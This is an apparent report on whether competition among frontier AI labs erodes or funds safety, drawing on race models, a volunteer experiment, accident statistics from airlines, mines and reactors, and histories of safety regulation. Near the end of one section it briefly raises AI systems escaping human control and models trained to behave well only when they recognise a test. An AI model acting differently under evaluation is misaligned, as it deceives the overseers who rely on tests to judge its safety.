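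In the first version of the two-lab game, a fine of 12 for going fast would make staying safe the better choice whatever the rival does. The fine would cut the fast lab's winnings from 56 to 44 against a safe rival and from 25 to 13 against a fast one. Customers could have the same effect by refusing to buy from the fast lab.

Customers push a company toward safety only if they can tell which product is safer, they care about the difference, and the company expects to sell to them for years. Liability does so only if courts can identify who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay. Regulation does so only if inspectors understand the product and can act in time.

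Askell and colleagues argue that AI meets these conditions poorly. Customers can't inspect a complex model, and even the company that made it may not know how it will fail. Many of the people an AI system harms never bought it, such as a defendant assessed by a court using biased software. Companies can move to another country to avoid strict rules, and the technology may change faster than the law.

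Liability works less well for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a lab worth $100 billion does $1 trillion of damage, the courts can recover at most a tenth of it, so the lab has little financial reason to care about the rest. This weakens the claim that rapid AI progress funds its own safety work, since customers give labs good reasons to fix the everyday faults they notice but much weaker reasons to prevent a rare disaster.

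The same analysis also gives some reasons for optimism. Being first may matter less than it does in the race models, because a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward a rival that keeps its word and retaliate against one that doesn't. Askell and colleagues therefore warn that one-off games like the one above probably make cooperation look harder than it is. They make an exception for very rapid progress, which would leave fewer chances to respond to a rival that cheats.

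### How much faster rivals go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan quantifies the effect of rivalry by putting three competing labs into the takeoff model from the previous section, which had one lab facing a regulator. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to use for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. When labs put half of their computing power into capability research, they move at the earlier model's full speed, so the takeoff to AI that beats top human experts again lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

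The calculation gives the smallest safety improvement for which a lab will accept a month of delay. Gan measures the improvement by the fall in total hazard over the takeoff.

1. If all three labs slow down together, the only cost is that their profits arrive a month later. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers total hazard by at least 0.0025.
2. A lab that slows down alone delays its own profits by just as much, but it removes only a third as much of the industry's hazard. The month must therefore be three times as valuable before it is worth taking, which raises the threshold to 0.0075. This is the effect of the externality.
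3. The lab also loses ground in the contest for the commercial prize. Gan assumes that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. This adds 0.075 and brings the threshold to about 0.083.

A racing lab therefore demands about 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the three labs would if they decided together. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the labs would put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research and take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 6%. This rule leaves out the interests of the other people a catastrophe would kill and the customers who would have to wait for better AI.

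Which of the two forces matters more depends on which is removed first. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the labs would take 55 months and the risk would drop to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first had to count all the hazard from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would close only 39% of the original gap. The two shares average 65%, but because the forces multiply each other, no single figure for the contest's share is right. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race at the assumed speed, which builds a strong contest into the result.

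The race is faster and riskier with more labs. With two labs, takeoff lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53%, while with four it lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81%. If one of three labs alone cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow down somewhat and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it covered all three labs.

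The labs would also slow to the common pace if each published every capability finding immediately, since none could then get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep their best work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they do publish. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the calculation, so this is a weak argument for releasing everything.

### Safety budgets and pace

The most useful result for the self-funding claim comes from varying the safety budget and the pace separately. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model when every lab must use the stated share of its computing power for safety research.

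| Safety share of each lab's computing power | Labs race | Labs follow the best common pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Multiplying the safety share by five lowers the risk by 21.4 percentage points if the labs keep racing. Adopting a common pace lowers it by 69.2 points with no increase in the safety share. An industry could greatly increase its safety share and still face a more than even chance of catastrophe.

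Part of the reason is that the labs respond to better safety by speeding up. When every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. Takeoff then lasts about 16 months instead of 18. The labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but the faster race leaves it at 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

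The table favors the common pace because it compares a bigger safety budget with a near halt in capability research. A government might not be able to sustain that for more than four extra years. If the common rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the lowest risk it could achieve with a 5% safety share is 47%. That is only a little lower than the 53.6% from racing with a 25% safety share, so a one-year delay and a fivefold increase in safety spending have fairly similar effects.

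Safety budgets and pace can be set separately, but slowing down helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. If labs learned nothing from that research, slowing down would only prolong the time spent with dangerous systems, so racing labs would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. A policy that covers only one of the two leaves labs free to choose the other. In the model, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

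All of these figures depend on illustrative inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are the same forecasters' judgments as before, and Gan assumed many of the others. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common pace lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of about 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the other incentives alone would push labs to go faster than the assumed speed, so no strength of contest would make them race at that speed.

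The model also fixes the share of computing power used for safety, so it can't show whether competition makes labs cut that share. A lab that could choose its own share would move computing power from serving customers to safety research, because customers bring in no money in the model's payoffs. Total computing power grows over time, but in the model 5% of a much larger total produces no more safety knowledge per month than 5% of a small one. This rules out one of the main ways growth might fund safety work, and a model that included it would support the self-funding claim more.

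### Secrecy, splitting up the industry, and subsidies

Other recent models differ in how the number of labs affects risk. According to Gan's summary, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, starts with a fixed pool of industry resources and finds that dividing it among more labs shifts resources towards speed. In Gan's own model, each new lab brings its own computing power, so the industry grows. If each lab also adds a fixed amount of hazard, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one lab to five. Breaking up a large company is therefore a different change from letting a new one enter, though both increase the danger in these models.

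In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold and share the risk of disaster. According to Gan's summary, low risk can keep the firms racing forever, while high risk rules this out. Similarly, raising the danger in the two-lab game made mutual safety possible. This effect shouldn't be relied on, because labs have to recognise the danger before they will hold back.

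Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to an agreed pace. This is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information increases risk, because the two results concern different situations. With no agreement, a team that can't see how close its rivals are has less reason to cut corners. Once labs have agreed to slow down, each needs to know whether the others are cheating.

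In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager study two ways money can enter these games, through the price of computing power and through government subsidies for safety. In the two-lab game, the effect of a subsidy depends on its conditions. If a government gives each lab 12 regardless of what the lab does, every payoff in the table rises by 12 and both labs still go fast. If it pays 12 only to a lab that stays safe, staying safe is worth 57 against a safe rival and 26 against a fast one, more than going fast in both cases. The effect of cheaper computing power is harder to judge, because a lab can use it to run more safety tests or to train a bigger model.

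Race models generally point towards the claim that competition erodes safety. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, note that companies in these models typically compete by sacrificing safety. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they assume a trade-off between safety and performance. Some safety work, such as RLHF, makes a product easier to sell, and a lab has no reason to cut that work when a rival catches up. The models apply better to work that customers wouldn't miss, such as spending three more months testing a finished system for a rare failure.

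### An AI race with paid volunteers

People don't always behave as game theory predicts, so experiments with real money are a useful check. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and told them that each represented a company in a technological race. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, helped fund the work.

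In every round, both players chose SAFE or UNSAFE. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both chose SAFE, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose UNSAFE, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize equally.

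Only the winner could suffer a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%. But from the second round on, players chose UNSAFE at nearly the same rate in both groups, 55.8% of the time at the 60% maximum and 56.4% at the 90% maximum. The researchers had also predicted that a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would be related to how often that player chose UNSAFE, but they found no significant relationship. After seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted, they added a group with a 10% maximum, where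 players chose UNSAFE more often, 64.0% of the time.

The rules may explain why a maximum setback risk of 90% deterred so few people. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a player who is also always safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses UNSAFE once wins outright, and even at the 90% maximum the chance of a setback is only 10%, so the expected earnings are about 99. A little unsafe play was very profitable in every group. That choice is a bit like a lab skipping one test to launch a week before its rival, but these incentives make the experiment a poor test of how people respond to a really high risk.

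After their predictions failed, the researchers ran exploratory regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose UNSAFE were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence that people copy their rivals is suggestive, but it is weaker in an analysis that allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout. For players who had just been safe, the effect of the rival's last move shrank and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may just be two incautious people playing each other. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading these associations as cause and effect.

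The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose UNSAFE, but the result was barely significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). When a player had just been unsafe and the rival had been safe, a player who was further behind was less likely to choose UNSAFE. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows a weak tendency for players who were ahead to be more unsafe. The experiment gives only weak support for the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, though the idea is plausible.

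The researchers also didn't vary the competition. Everyone had one rival and the same prize. The experiment shows how people behaved within a race, but because nobody worked alone, it can't show how much safer they would have been without one.

### What small games leave out

A setback in this experiment hurt only the winner, whereas the worst AI disasters would hurt everyone. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues used a game in which groups had to pay to avert a shared loss. Suppose four people have 50 units each and face an 80% chance of losing everything unless they raise 80 between them. If each pays 20, they all keep 30. If nobody pays, each keeps 10 on average. But anyone who believes the other three will raise the whole sum can pay nothing and expect to keep 50.

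Players in that game are tempted to leave safety to others, but there is no prize for getting ahead. The AI race experiment includes such a prize but no shared loss. Frontier labs and the labs in Gan's model face both at once, so neither experiment tests the combination that makes the model's race so dangerous.

The stakes were also tiny. The session took about 20 minutes, and players could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. They were anonymous strangers who couldn't talk to each other, sign an agreement or build a reputation. A company has lawyers, regulators and customers to worry about, employees who may resign if it behaves recklessly, and investors who may replace a chief executive for coming second. Some of these pressures encourage caution and others discourage it, so we can't infer from the experiment whether a real lab would be more or less careful than the volunteers.

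## Statistical studies of profit, competition and accidents in other industries

Experiments with volunteers playing for £5 are weak evidence of how real companies behave. Airlines, factories, mines and power stations have reported their accidents to governments for decades, and economists have used these records to study whether companies get safer as they get richer. They have found that it depends on where the money comes from.

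This section distinguishes three effects. A *profit effect* occurs when a company gets more cash while the value of its output stays the same. A *boom effect* occurs when the price of its output rises, which brings in cash but also makes each hour of production more valuable. A *competition effect* occurs when a company loses a protected market and has to sell at market prices. Frontier labs experience all three at once, so a study of any one effect answers only part of the question.

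### Profit and airline accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She compared each year's accident rate with the previous year's margin, because an accident can reduce profits. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected all airlines.

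A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. This counts against the idea that some airlines have managers who are good at both making money and preventing accidents. But profits were not randomly assigned, and a change of management could still have improved both at once.

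The effect seems strongest among small airlines and is unclear among the six largest. There were too few accidents to establish this difference, but it is clearer in reports of lesser incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, one extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4% to 8% fewer incidents, whereas large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Incident reports are a doubtful measure of safety, because a careful airline may report more of its mistakes.

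Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may supervise them more closely. If access to finance explains the result, extra profit should do little for safety at frontier AI labs, because they can raise money very easily. If supervision explains it, the labs may be more like the small airlines, because no regulator watches them as closely as the FAA watches a major carrier.

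However, Peter Madsen's later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, his university. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident became 7% less likely. Accidents were therefore most likely when an airline was close to its goal and a small saving could decide whether it got there. Caskey and Ozel reported in 2017 that companies that barely met earnings forecasts also had higher workplace injury rates than those that missed or comfortably beat them. Even a rich AI lab may be under similar pressure when it is about to miss a launch date.

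### Debt and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, looked for an effect of profit on injuries across the wider US economy. They matched injury records from 25,380 workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, the injury rate at its workplaces rose the following year by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. These figures compare each workplace with itself over time. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but that relationship disappeared in the same comparison.

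Debt is a poor guide to cause and effect, since a badly run company may have both heavy debts and dangerous factories. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at companies with foreign profits, compared with similar companies without them.
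- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, injuries rose at companies that had a lot of debt to repay within the year.
- When oil prices rose, injuries fell at workplaces that had nothing to do with oil but belonged to oil producers.

Their estimates imply that a very large increase in yearly cash flow, equal to about 15% of a company's assets, would cut injuries by 8% to 12%. Each comparison has weaknesses. The oil result relies on only 150 workplaces at 19 companies, and in the credit crisis comparison, the two groups of companies had different injury trends before the crisis. But the comparisons involve mostly different companies and all point the same way, so coincidence is a less likely explanation.

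These studies are fairly good evidence that a shortage of money makes workplaces more dangerous, but weaker evidence that extra money makes a rich company safer. The tax holiday and the oil boom had greater benefits at companies with more debt, which suggests that the cash helped mainly by relieving a shortage.

Companies also pay part of the cost when their own workers are injured, through higher wages, lost production and insurance. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate this at about $99,000 per injury, though the figure depends on many assumptions. If companies short of cash neglect a danger that costs them this much, they have even less reason to spend money preventing one that mostly threatens people outside the company.

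### Why mines became more dangerous in booms

A boom gives a company more money for safety but also more reason to put off maintenance, because stopping work costs more in lost sales. Suppose a mine loses 10 tonnes of metal whenever it closes for a day of maintenance. The closure costs $50,000 in lost sales when the metal sells for $5,000 a tonne, and $100,000 when it sells for $10,000.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) measured which effect was stronger in US mines producing 16 metals between 1983 and 2015. World markets set the prices of these metals, and American mines are too small to influence them much, so price changes are a good natural test. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, hours worked rose by 0.33% and injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% in the next quarter. If the same relationship holds for large changes, doubling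 the price would raise the injury rate by about 11%.

Workers may be more willing to report injuries in a boom because they're less afraid of losing their jobs, but severe injuries, which are harder to hide, also increased. The arrival of inexperienced workers explains only part of the rise, since injuries increased among longer-serving workers as well. A harder problem is that high prices make it worthwhile to dig in more dangerous places, so some of the extra injuries may be due to conditions there instead of neglect. But routine inspections also found 0.13% more safety violations for each 1% rise in price, including more that inspectors blamed on serious negligence by the operator, which suggests that managers were paying less attention to safety.

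Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of extra cash from that of pressure to produce. Some companies own mines that produce different metals, so a rise in the price of silver can give a company more money to spend at its gold mine without making gold any more valuable. When the prices of the metals from the company's other mines rose by 1%, a mine's injury rate fell by 0.021%. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company didn't produce had no such effect. Extra cash made mines safer, as the work on airlines and debt would suggest, but when it came from a boom in the mine's own metal, the pressure to produce outweighed this benefit.

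Injuries also rose about twice as much in response to a mine's own price when the mine belonged to a company with several mines. This is probably because such a mine can already get money from the company's other mines, so a high price does little to relieve a shortage but still encourages hurry. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.058), and large mining companies differ from small ones in other ways. If this explanation is right, though, it weakens the self-funding claim. Frontier labs already have access to enormous sums, so an AI boom may greatly increase the pressure to release models early while adding very little to what the labs can afford to spend on safety.

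### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

For decades, regulated utilities ran America's nuclear power stations and charged prices based on their costs. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

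*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at reactors they kept. This method accounts for improvements across the industry and for lasting differences between plants. Hausman counted fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, and also looked at workers' exposure to radiation. On these measures, the sold reactors, which operated in competitive markets, did no worse than the others and may have improved more. They also ran more of the time. Hausman cites an estimate from *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales.

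She attributes this to the cost of an outage. A reactor is very expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If each one sells for $40 and costs $10 to produce, a shutdown costs the owner $720,000 a day, or nearly $22 million over 30 days, before any repairs. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to worry about outages.

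The cost of an outage protects the public only if dangerous plants have to close. Some faults stop a reactor by themselves, but an owner might prefer to keep running one with a hidden crack. Hausman says her explanation relies heavily on a strong regulator that can shut unsafe plants, and that the result might not hold under weaker rules. Without pressure from the regulator and the industry's own safety institute, owners would have too little incentive to keep plants safe, because the law limits what they have to pay after a catastrophe. She also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, since few future profits are left to protect.

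The evidence for an improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods and found a much smaller effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the sales had no significant effect on malfunctions. Hausman (2019) responded in the same journal with *Comment*. The safest conclusion is that researchers have neither found that the sales did any harm nor ruled it out.

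The US government stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety rules. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards.

Neither case was much like a race between frontier labs, because electricity buyers don't pay a premium to the company that generates a megawatt-hour first. The reactors' new owners also bought plants that others had already designed, licensed and tested. These cases show that a mature industry under strict safety rules can cope with market prices, but AI labs compete mainly over what they build next.

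### Which countries clean up as they get richer

The best-known evidence that growth can eventually reduce the damage it causes comes from pollution. In "Economic Growth and the Environment" (1995), Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared air pollution in cities and water pollution in rivers across countries with different incomes. For most pollutants, conditions worsened as countries began to grow and improved as they got richer, usually before income reached $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars. Economists call this pattern the *environmental Kuznets curve*, and the risk Kuznets curve is modeled on it. Grossman and Krueger suggested that richer citizens had demanded stricter rules, and didn't think the improvement was automatic.

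David Stern's "The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve" (2004) criticizes the statistics behind the curve. Comparing Bangladesh with Germany in the same year doesn't show how much Bangladesh will pollute when it reaches Germany's income. Countries also differ in many other ways that affect pollution, and two quantities that both change steadily over time can appear related when they aren't. The results also depend on which countries are studied. In 2001 Stern and Michael Common found that sulphur emissions per person rose and then fell with income among rich countries, but kept rising with income in a worldwide sample.

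Stern also pointed out that some developing countries adopt rich countries' pollution standards after only a short delay. This is hopeful, because it means a country can control pollution before it gets rich. But it also means that cleaner air in richer countries may be due as much to new technology and laws copied from other countries as to wealth.

The curve fits some pollutants better than others. People can see and smell smoke and know roughly where it comes from, and a city that pays to remove it gets cleaner air within a few years. Carbon dioxide is invisible, spreads through the whole atmosphere and causes much of its damage decades later, so most of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to other countries and to people who aren't born yet. Some rich countries have reduced their carbon emissions, but world emissions were still rising in the 2020s, long after most rich cities had cleaned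 up their smoke.

Everyday AI failures, such as a chatbot leaking a customer's files, are like smoke, while the dangers that could kill large numbers of people are more like carbon dioxide. Some of these dangers may be even harder to control than carbon dioxide. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide every day, but nobody can measure as reliably how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face can reveal part of this danger before a catastrophe, but the curve depends on people noticing the damage for years and then paying to reduce it.

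### Why the reactors and the mines had different results

The reactors and the mines both had a regulator, so having one doesn't explain the difference between them. Federal rules required inspections of every underground mine four times a year and every surface mine twice a year. Mines also had to report injuries, so their failures were visible too.

A more likely reason is that safety work conflicted with production in the mines but often helped it in the reactors. Training miners and maintaining machinery stops production, which costs more when metal prices are high. In a power station, an accident stops production, so preventing one makes money, especially when electricity is expensive. The penalties may also have worked differently. Mines paid a fine for each violation, and a fixed fine matters less as metal prices rise, whereas the cost of shutting down a reactor rises with the price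 of electricity.

This suggests that growth improves safety when outsiders can see failures and a regulator can stop production until the company fixes them. An AI lab that has to withdraw a faulty product is like the reactor, because it loses revenue until the product works again. Before release, a lab is more like the mine, because each extra month of testing delays sales, and the delay costs more as the market grows. A regulator could change this by banning the release of untested models, so that skipping the tests would no longer save time. A fixed fine would be much less effective in a boom, because it would not rise with the cost of delay.

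### Disasters too rare to count

All the accident studies measure fairly common events, because researchers can't learn much from very rare ones. Fatal airline accidents are much more common than nuclear meltdowns, but even they were too rare for precise estimates in Rose's sample. The average airline had one about every six years, so she mostly analysed fatal and non-fatal accidents together.

If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in a year, fifty reactors would have about a 95% chance of running for ten years without a meltdown. If competition doubled the risk, they would still have about a 90% chance, so ten years without a meltdown would be very weak evidence about whether competition had doubled it.

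Hausman acknowledges that she can't measure the risk of catastrophe directly and has to assume it rises and falls with smaller failures. That assumption is reasonable when a disaster results from a chain of ordinary malfunctions, but it can be badly wrong. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Cohn and Wardlaw note that investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Two years later, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had relied on injury rates to judge safety at its refineries. Those rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, and they had improved while the danger of an explosion remained.

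AI companies could make the same mistake if they judged their systems by how often customers complain. A model can give fewer wrong answers every year and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. One kind of safety could even get worse as the other improves, if training that removes visible faults also teaches a model to behave well only when it recognises a test.

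## Industries that came to pay for their own safety bodies

The mines and reactors in those studies already had inspectors. In most dangerous industries, it took decades to set up inspectorates and find the money for them. Steamboats, airlines, nuclear power and medicines are four American cases where this eventually happened. These industries could often afford safety long before anyone made them pay for it, whereas if the self-funding claim holds for them, growth should have brought the money for safety with it.

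### Steam boilers

Steamboats spread quickly on the Mississippi and the other western rivers. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that passengers and crew travelled 50 million miles on them in 1825 and almost 2.8 billion in 1860. The boilers often exploded, usually at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to save time, but the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. By one estimate, explosions killed about 3,270 people across the country between 1816 and 1848.

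Congress acted only after major disasters, and sometimes not even then. An explosion that killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824 led to a bill that soon failed. In 1830 the Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis and killed about 60. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers explode. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team ran experiments and blew up boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen, and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure.

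This was good safety research, but it didn't reach many of the people who ran the boats. The Institute published the report in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies. Confusion about the causes of explosions continued until at least 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that year. Boat owners had to pay for two inspections a year at $5 each. Inspectors had no other income, and the law didn't set a standard for boilers to meet. Many inspections were careless and some were fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. Langlois and colleagues found that the law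 had no measurable effect on safety.

Congress tried again in 1852, after seven explosions in eight months had killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. This time the government paid for the inspections, as western boat owners had asked. Federal inspectors tested each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. They could also order repairs at any time and license engineers and pilots.

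Estimates by Langlois and colleagues work out to about 24 deaths per 100 million miles travelled in the 1830s, 8 in the 1840s and 3 between 1853 and 1860. Most of the improvement therefore came before the effective law. Builders and crews learned from experience, and around 1850 owners adopted better water gauges and pumps that kept working when the boat stopped. This supports part of the self-funding claim, since a growing industry made its product safer with little outside pressure.

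But people were also travelling much more. The same estimates imply about 930 deaths in the 1830s and 840 in the 1840s, so a two-thirds fall in the risk per mile barely reduced the number of people killed. Explosions killed more than 200 people a year from 1850 to 1852, and about 70 a year from 1853 to 1860. Explosions per mile in the later period averaged 63% below the level expected from earlier trends. The law probably caused much of the drop, though the new pumps had spread at nearly the same time.

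The 1852 law made taxpayers, rather than owners, pay for inspection, but it also changed the test and the inspectors' powers. Nobody can tell how much the change in who paid explains why inspection failed before the law and worked after it.

Privately funded organizations inspected factory boilers. In Britain, a Manchester association inspected boilers without insuring them, and in 1859 another company added insurance to the inspection, according to *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought this combination to the United States in 1866. The company, now called HSB, says its standards quickly became the specifications for designing and maintaining boilers.

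An insurer loses money when a boiler it has passed explodes, whereas the $5 inspector had already been paid and lost nothing. Hartford's inspectors seem to have been careful. In January 1871 they examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a notice reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). We can't tell from these counts how many explosions the inspections prevented. An insurer also needs a record of past losses to set a sensible premium. Boiler explosions were common enough to provide one, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

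### Airlines

In the 1920s, companies that hoped to make money from flying pressed the federal government to set safety standards, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the FAA's biography of the first federal aviation regulator. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, and by the end of the year the government had issued rules requiring licences for pilots and commercial aircraft.

This is the best evidence in the four cases that growth can create its own demand for safety. An airline can't sell many tickets to people who are afraid of crashing, and one careless company can frighten everyone's customers. But the industry asked for rules without offering to pay for them. General taxpayers funded the aviation agency's entire budget until the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Spending Guarantee Mechanisms*.

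By 1956, American aircraft were making 65 million takeoffs and landings a year. Apart from radar around major airports, air traffic control had changed little since it was devised two decades earlier for airliners that flew at 160 miles an hour, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*. In the 1950s, the country had 14 or 15 major air accidents a year and only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other dangerous industries after the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

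On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Better air traffic control would almost certainly have prevented it. President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser to plan a new system four months earlier, and the collision made that work urgent. The adviser sent an early report to Congress, which created a temporary modernisation board in August 1957. Two collisions between airliners and military jets then killed 61 people in April and May 1958. Members of Congress introduced bills for a new agency the day after the second collision. Eisenhower signed the law creating the agency that August, months before his staff had planned to submit a proposal.

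Getting the industry to pay for the agency took much longer. Eisenhower asked for higher fuel taxes on aviation in three successive budgets, and Congress ignored him each time. The last proposal would have raised $108 million a year, about a fifth of the $513 million the agency expected to spend on operations and new facilities. Congress did not create a trust fund supported by taxes on tickets, cargo and fuel until 1970. These taxes are a *levy*, a fee or tax that an industry must pay to fund its oversight.

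A levy can raise plenty of money and still leave a safety agency dependent on yearly political bargaining. President Nixon's officials wanted the aviation levy to pay for nearly everything the agency did, including air traffic controllers' salaries. Many members of Congress wanted it mainly for airports and equipment, and in 1971 Congress banned its use for operating costs. From 1973 to 1976, general taxpayers covered between 56% and 83% of the agency's budget each year, while the trust fund's unspent balance grew to $1.7 billion. In 1980 a dispute over the fund caused its authorisation to lapse for almost two years, and the revenue stopped.

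Domestic passengers paid a ticket tax of 8% in 1972, 10% in 1992 and 7.5% in 2026, according to Airlines for America's *Data & Statistics*. Revenue from a percentage tax grows with sales, so Congress doesn't have to vote for a bigger safety budget every time people fly more. Revenue also falls when people fly less, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the agency needed more money from general taxes.

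The FAA's *Airport and Airway Trust Fund (AATF) Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the trust fund's share of the agency's budget at 93% in the 2025 financial year. That figure excludes $12.5 billion that Congress provided separately for air traffic control and $5 billion for infrastructure. With those included, the fund's share was about half.

Between 1955 and 1991, the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold while accidents fell to four or five a year, so accidents per flight fell by about 97% or more. Better aircraft, Boeing's wish to sell them, and the new agency all contributed, but we can't tell from these totals how much each one mattered.

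### Nuclear power

The government began by reducing what the nuclear power industry might have to pay for an accident. Private insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of one, and utilities were reluctant to build reactors without cover. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act capped liability at $560 million per accident and committed the government to providing $500 million of it. The cap helped the industry grow to about 70 operating reactors by 1979, but it also weakened owners' reasons to be careful.

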